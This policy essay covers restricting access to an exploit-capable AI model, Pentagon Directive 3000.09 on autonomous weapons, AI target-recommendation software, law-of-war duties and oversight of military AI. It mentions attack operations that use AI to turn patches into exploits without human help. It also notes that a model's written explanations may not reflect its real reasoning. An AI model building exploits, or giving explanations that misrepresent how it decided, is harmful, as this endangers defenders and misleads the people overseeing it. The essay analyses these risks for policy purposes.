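Restricting access to an AI model leaves out most defenders, such as small companies, hospitals and volunteer projects, while attackers are already using other models. Help Net Security reports that Google found at least one attack operation that no longer needs a person to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so those who install it late are in more danger than before. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) presents Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from public clues, which makes it less useful to keep a flaw secret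 while developers prepare the fix. Anthropic itself accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though it considers these models worse at exploiting them.

Restricting access to a model also makes the company's claims about it hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic withholds the details, but he offers no measurements of his own. AISI's simulated attacks give Anthropic's claim some support, but they test how well models break into networks, not how well they find flaws in code. To settle the question, independent researchers would need access to both Mythos and the models it is compared with.

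In August, Anthropic introduced an intermediate arrangement that lets business customers scan their code with a newer model, Mythos 5, and receive the results without direct access to the model (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). It also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. The scanning arrangement helps more defenders without giving out a tool for writing exploits. One drawback is that Anthropic accumulates a long list of unrepaired flaws in other people's software, which intruders would want to steal.

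The case for restriction is strongest for the ability to build working exploits, which most defenders need less often than the ability to find and repair flaws. It is also stronger where staff can repair flaws quickly, as at Mozilla, than in projects whose volunteers are already overwhelmed. In July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that is meant to speed up repairs and should involve the Department of Defense. Without more people to check and install patches, extending the restriction would mainly add to the flaws defenders have not fixed.

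## Rules that require human judgment

The usual safeguard for military AI, as for AI agents on computer networks, is to require a person to approve its riskier actions. The main American rule of this kind is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons, but much of the AI used in recent wars only recommends targets.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

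The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but an order to attack any tank of a certain model leaves the selection to the software. The table applies these definitions to systems like those in earlier sections, assuming US forces used them.

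| System | Category | Needs senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot picked | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous weapon for local defence | No |
| Drone that attacks any tank it recognises in an area | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Not a weapon system | Outside the directive |
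| Software that breaks into enemy networks | Cyber capability | Outside the directive |

A weapon that needs senior review must get approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before troops receive it. These officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before troops receive the weapon, its developers must also have completed a legal review and arranged to monitor it for changes in its data and surroundings. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

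The directive also deals with distribution shift. An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, targets, operating environment or the enemy's likely countermeasures change substantially. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it would have to stop.

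The exemption for local defence makes sense because crews may have only seconds to react. But weapons such as Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, can qualify for it. Exempt weapons must still pass realistic tests and have controls that trained operators can readily understand.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. The Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon had again left "appropriate levels" undefined. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

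In her Perry World House essay, Lauren Kahn defends the flexible wording because it can cover the full range of military AI. Her example is an F/A-18 being catapulted off an aircraft carrier. Under the Navy's flight manual, the pilot stays "out of the loop" and monitors the launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and corrections by the pilot make a crash more likely.

A catapult launch is a narrow task that engineers can test repeatedly. Decisions about whom to attack vary far more, and the enemy is trying to deceive the machine. A flexible standard for human judgment is still reasonable, since a missile crew has seconds to decide and a targeting staff may have weeks. The Pentagon could keep the general wording and also state, for each system, how much time and what information the person in charge must have.

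The directive binds only the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to policing or border control. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop (2023) that the directive excluded cyber systems because other policies already governed them.

### Software that recommends but does not fire

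In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. They blame this gap on a mistaken belief that such software leaves human judgment intact. In their view, the software shapes the choice before the person begins to decide.

The directive's text supports them, because it excludes any system that is not a weapon system. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out potential targets to operators, so a lawyer could argue that software linked to a launcher, as in Maven's 2020 test, is part of a weapon. Even then, the software would not need the three senior officials' review, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.

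It would still have to meet the directive's other standards. Operators would need clear information about what the system was doing, and staff would need a way to audit its data sources. If these standards had applied to Maven before the strike on the school at Minab, testers would have had a reason to check whether reviewers could see the age of a target record.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. They would make one named person accountable for each engagement, require logs and legal reviews, and have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. With four stages and 15 minutes per review, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 staff-hours. The reviews after the first would add little if they all relied on the same record.

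An extended directive would also need a boundary, because armed forces use decision support for many harmless purposes. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reported Israeli practice that such systems increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets. Those three functions could mark the boundary, so that the directive would cover a program that nominates buildings for attack but not one that forecasts demand for spare parts.

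The directive seems not to have changed in 2026. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing after US forces had used decision support in Iran, still describe it as the Pentagon's principal policy on lethal autonomy. But related policy has changed. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes an AI strategy that the Secretary of Defense issued in January. The strategy puts speed first and calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

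A supplier's restrictions on how the military uses its model are therefore unlikely to serve as a safeguard. Congress has provided for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. That framework could eventually set tests for decision support even if the directive never covers it.

### One target and three legal duties

The law of war applies to an attack whatever tool helped to plan it. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military buildings from civilian ones, and to attack only combatants and military buildings. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) stresses that these rules already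 apply to autonomous weapons.

Anna Greipl notes in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that one of the main treaty provisions, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The provision implies that a human is responsible for taking precautions.

Suppose a system recommends bombing a garage in a town because it has calculated that fighters are probably repairing rocket launchers inside. The officer's screen shows the coordinates, a score of 0.92 and a suggested bomb.

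To meet the duty of distinction, the commander must know what connects the garage with the launchers and whether they are still there. If they left last week, the garage may be an ordinary business again. The score doesn't show what the evidence is or how old it is. Greipl adds that a system's output can influence how officers classify someone even though the output has no legal force. For example, software trained to spot threatening movement might flag a civilian whose disability gives them a way of walking that was missing from the training data.

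Proportionality requires an estimate of both the civilian harm and the military advantage of a strike, and a score for how likely a building is to be military measures neither. A system may predict two civilian deaths from a strike on a garage, based on the number of people who live nearby, but the bakery next door might have 20 customers at noon and none at 3 a.m. The advantage depends on whether the garage contains four working launchers or a single wrecked one.

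Even if the attack would be proportionate, the commander has to look for feasible ways to reduce the harm. These could include using a smaller bomb, striking at 3 a.m., warning residents, or waiting until the launchers leave town. A screen that suggests a single bomb does not show these alternatives.

Better software could provide more of the information the commander needs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical system that lists its sources and confidence, estimates civilian harm and indicates when the only available munition has a larger blast. This would give a commander much more to question, but it would not show that the underlying intelligence was true.

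Which precautions are feasible depends on the time available. A crew under missile attack can't request new satellite images, but a staff planning to bomb a garage next week can. Commanders who run short of time because they approved more targets than their staff can check have a much weaker excuse for skipping a check.

### Oversight in practice

Rules also need people to carry them out. The Pentagon's "responsible AI" programme is meant to make AI trustworthy enough for troops to adopt it quickly. Directive 3000.09 requires any AI in weapons to be consistent with the programme's 2022 plan, but 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were incomplete in April 2026, according to a GAO finding reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

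The division that leads this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. That month, according to the GAO report, the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each of the three people, compared with about 38 each if all ten posts had been filled. The division does not review every use itself, because the armed services and defence agencies do most of the work, but with so few staff it can probably give each project little help.

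A council that brings these organisations together to discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four organisations told the GAO that more collaboration might have eased difficulties they had during that time. The council had no formal charter when the GAO reported.

The GAO also surveyed officials from ten projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives three of the results:

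- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system operationally.
- Four said the project's requirements did not align with the responsible-AI guidelines.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The six teams that found risks may have looked carefully. The three answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a model's accuracy can fall in new terrain without an obvious sign. Ten projects cannot show how common these problems are across 378 uses, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The guidelines also have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described them as a memo, not a department instruction.

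The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. Like the cuts to civilian-harm staff before Minab, the shortage leaves fewer people whose job is to find problems before an attack, though none of the reported findings links it to a wrong strike.

Some members of Congress share the concern. At a hearing on 16 September 2026, which Oliverio covered, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Five days later, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put adopting AI ahead of governing it effectively.

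Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that meaningful control requires a thorough understanding of a system's operating limits, which comes from development, testing and training. For example, an officer who does not know that a model fails in snow has no particular reason to distrust its output when it snows.

### Declarations and treaty talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers military AI in general, including decision support. Kahn notes that it also refers to automation bias. But the declaration is not legally binding.

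UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could produce binding rules on autonomous weapons. The protocols to this 1980 treaty already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. During the November 2026 review conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

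The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons ended early on 21 November with an agreement to continue work for two more years. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules, and any agreement needs the consent of all 128 parties.

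The conference president, Julien Thoeni, called the outcome an important achievement. A diplomat from a country that supports new law called it disappointing but said it could have been much worse. Evidence supports both views. Before the conference, a group of government experts had reached consensus on elements of possible rules, which is progress after more than a decade of talks. But the experts left open whether the rules would be binding.

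Some observers and former military officials suggest preparing for negotiations outside the convention. Willing states could agree on stricter rules there without a veto, but those rules would not bind the countries that stayed out. In either forum, a treaty limited to weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention would not cover systems such as Maven and Lavender, because a person approves their targets.

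### The cost of delay

The military case against tighter rules is that delay leads to deaths and that rivals will not wait. The GAO supports the second point, reporting that US adversaries are investing heavily in military AI. Kahn adds that requiring human control can make accidents more likely by giving more work to people already under stress.

The argument that waiting for a human check loses lives is sometimes right. Suppose a rocket launcher is killing one person every five minutes, and a 20-minute check would cut the chance of hitting the wrong vehicle from 10% to 2%. If a wrong strike would kill ten civilians, the check would save 0.8 lives on average, but four people would die during the delay. A wrong strike would also leave the launcher firing, but the additional deaths would justify the check only if staff needed more than three hours and 20 minutes to find the launcher again.

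For a building that poses no immediate threat, the same check takes 20 minutes of staff time, and the delay causes no deaths. The argument therefore supports faster procedures for urgent targets but doesn't justify skipping checks on fixed ones, such as the school at Minab.

The argument that rivals would gain an advantage is strongest against a ban on weapons that select their own targets. A force that gave them up might lose to one that kept them, and inspectors would struggle to verify a ban because the same drone can carry different software. The argument is much weaker against requirements for testing, record-keeping and checks of old intelligence, because an enemy that skips them gains no military advantage by bombing the wrong buildings faster.

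Good testing may even speed up adoption. The Pentagon argued in its 2022 plan that trustworthy AI would overcome users' hesitation. But speed alone is a poor measure of success, since troops can also adopt a system quickly when they trust it too much.

### When approval is a real check

A person who approves an attack needs time to examine it, so commanders have to limit the number of targets to what the people approving them have time to review. When a crew has only seconds, as in missile defence, people have to decide in advance when and where to allow automatic fire, and against which kinds of target.

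Greipl doubts that time limits and similar safeguards are enough. An officer who shares the assumptions built into the system could study its output for an hour and still miss its errors. The officer needs information the system did not use, such as a new photograph of the garage or a report from someone who has been inside. The screen should also show the date and origin of each piece of evidence. Asking for the officer's judgment before showing the system's output is not enough, since many people in the aircraft and drone experiments answered first and still deferred to the system.

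The officer must also have the authority to refuse a target without proving that the system is wrong. When superiors press for more targets, as Israeli officers said theirs did, a refusal can harm an officer's career, while a wrong approval may never be discovered.

During an exercise, a command can test its reviewers by planting targets it knows to be wrong. If the reviewers reject all 20 planted targets, the command can be 95% confident only that they miss less than about 14% of such errors. If they reject all 100, the limit falls to about 3%. The test should run at wartime speed, because reviewers who catch every error in a quiet week may miss many when targets arrive every two minutes.

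Records let investigators find out what happened. For each target, a log should record the system's recommendation and threshold, its sources and their dates, what the officer checked, how long the check took and whether anyone objected. Such a log would have shown whether Maven helped with the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A language model's written explanation is not an adequate substitute for a log, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

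The log should also name the people who set the threshold, the deadline and the number of reviewers. Otherwise, under the proposal to make one person accountable for each engagement, an officer who had only 20 seconds to decide could take the blame instead of the commander who set that limit.
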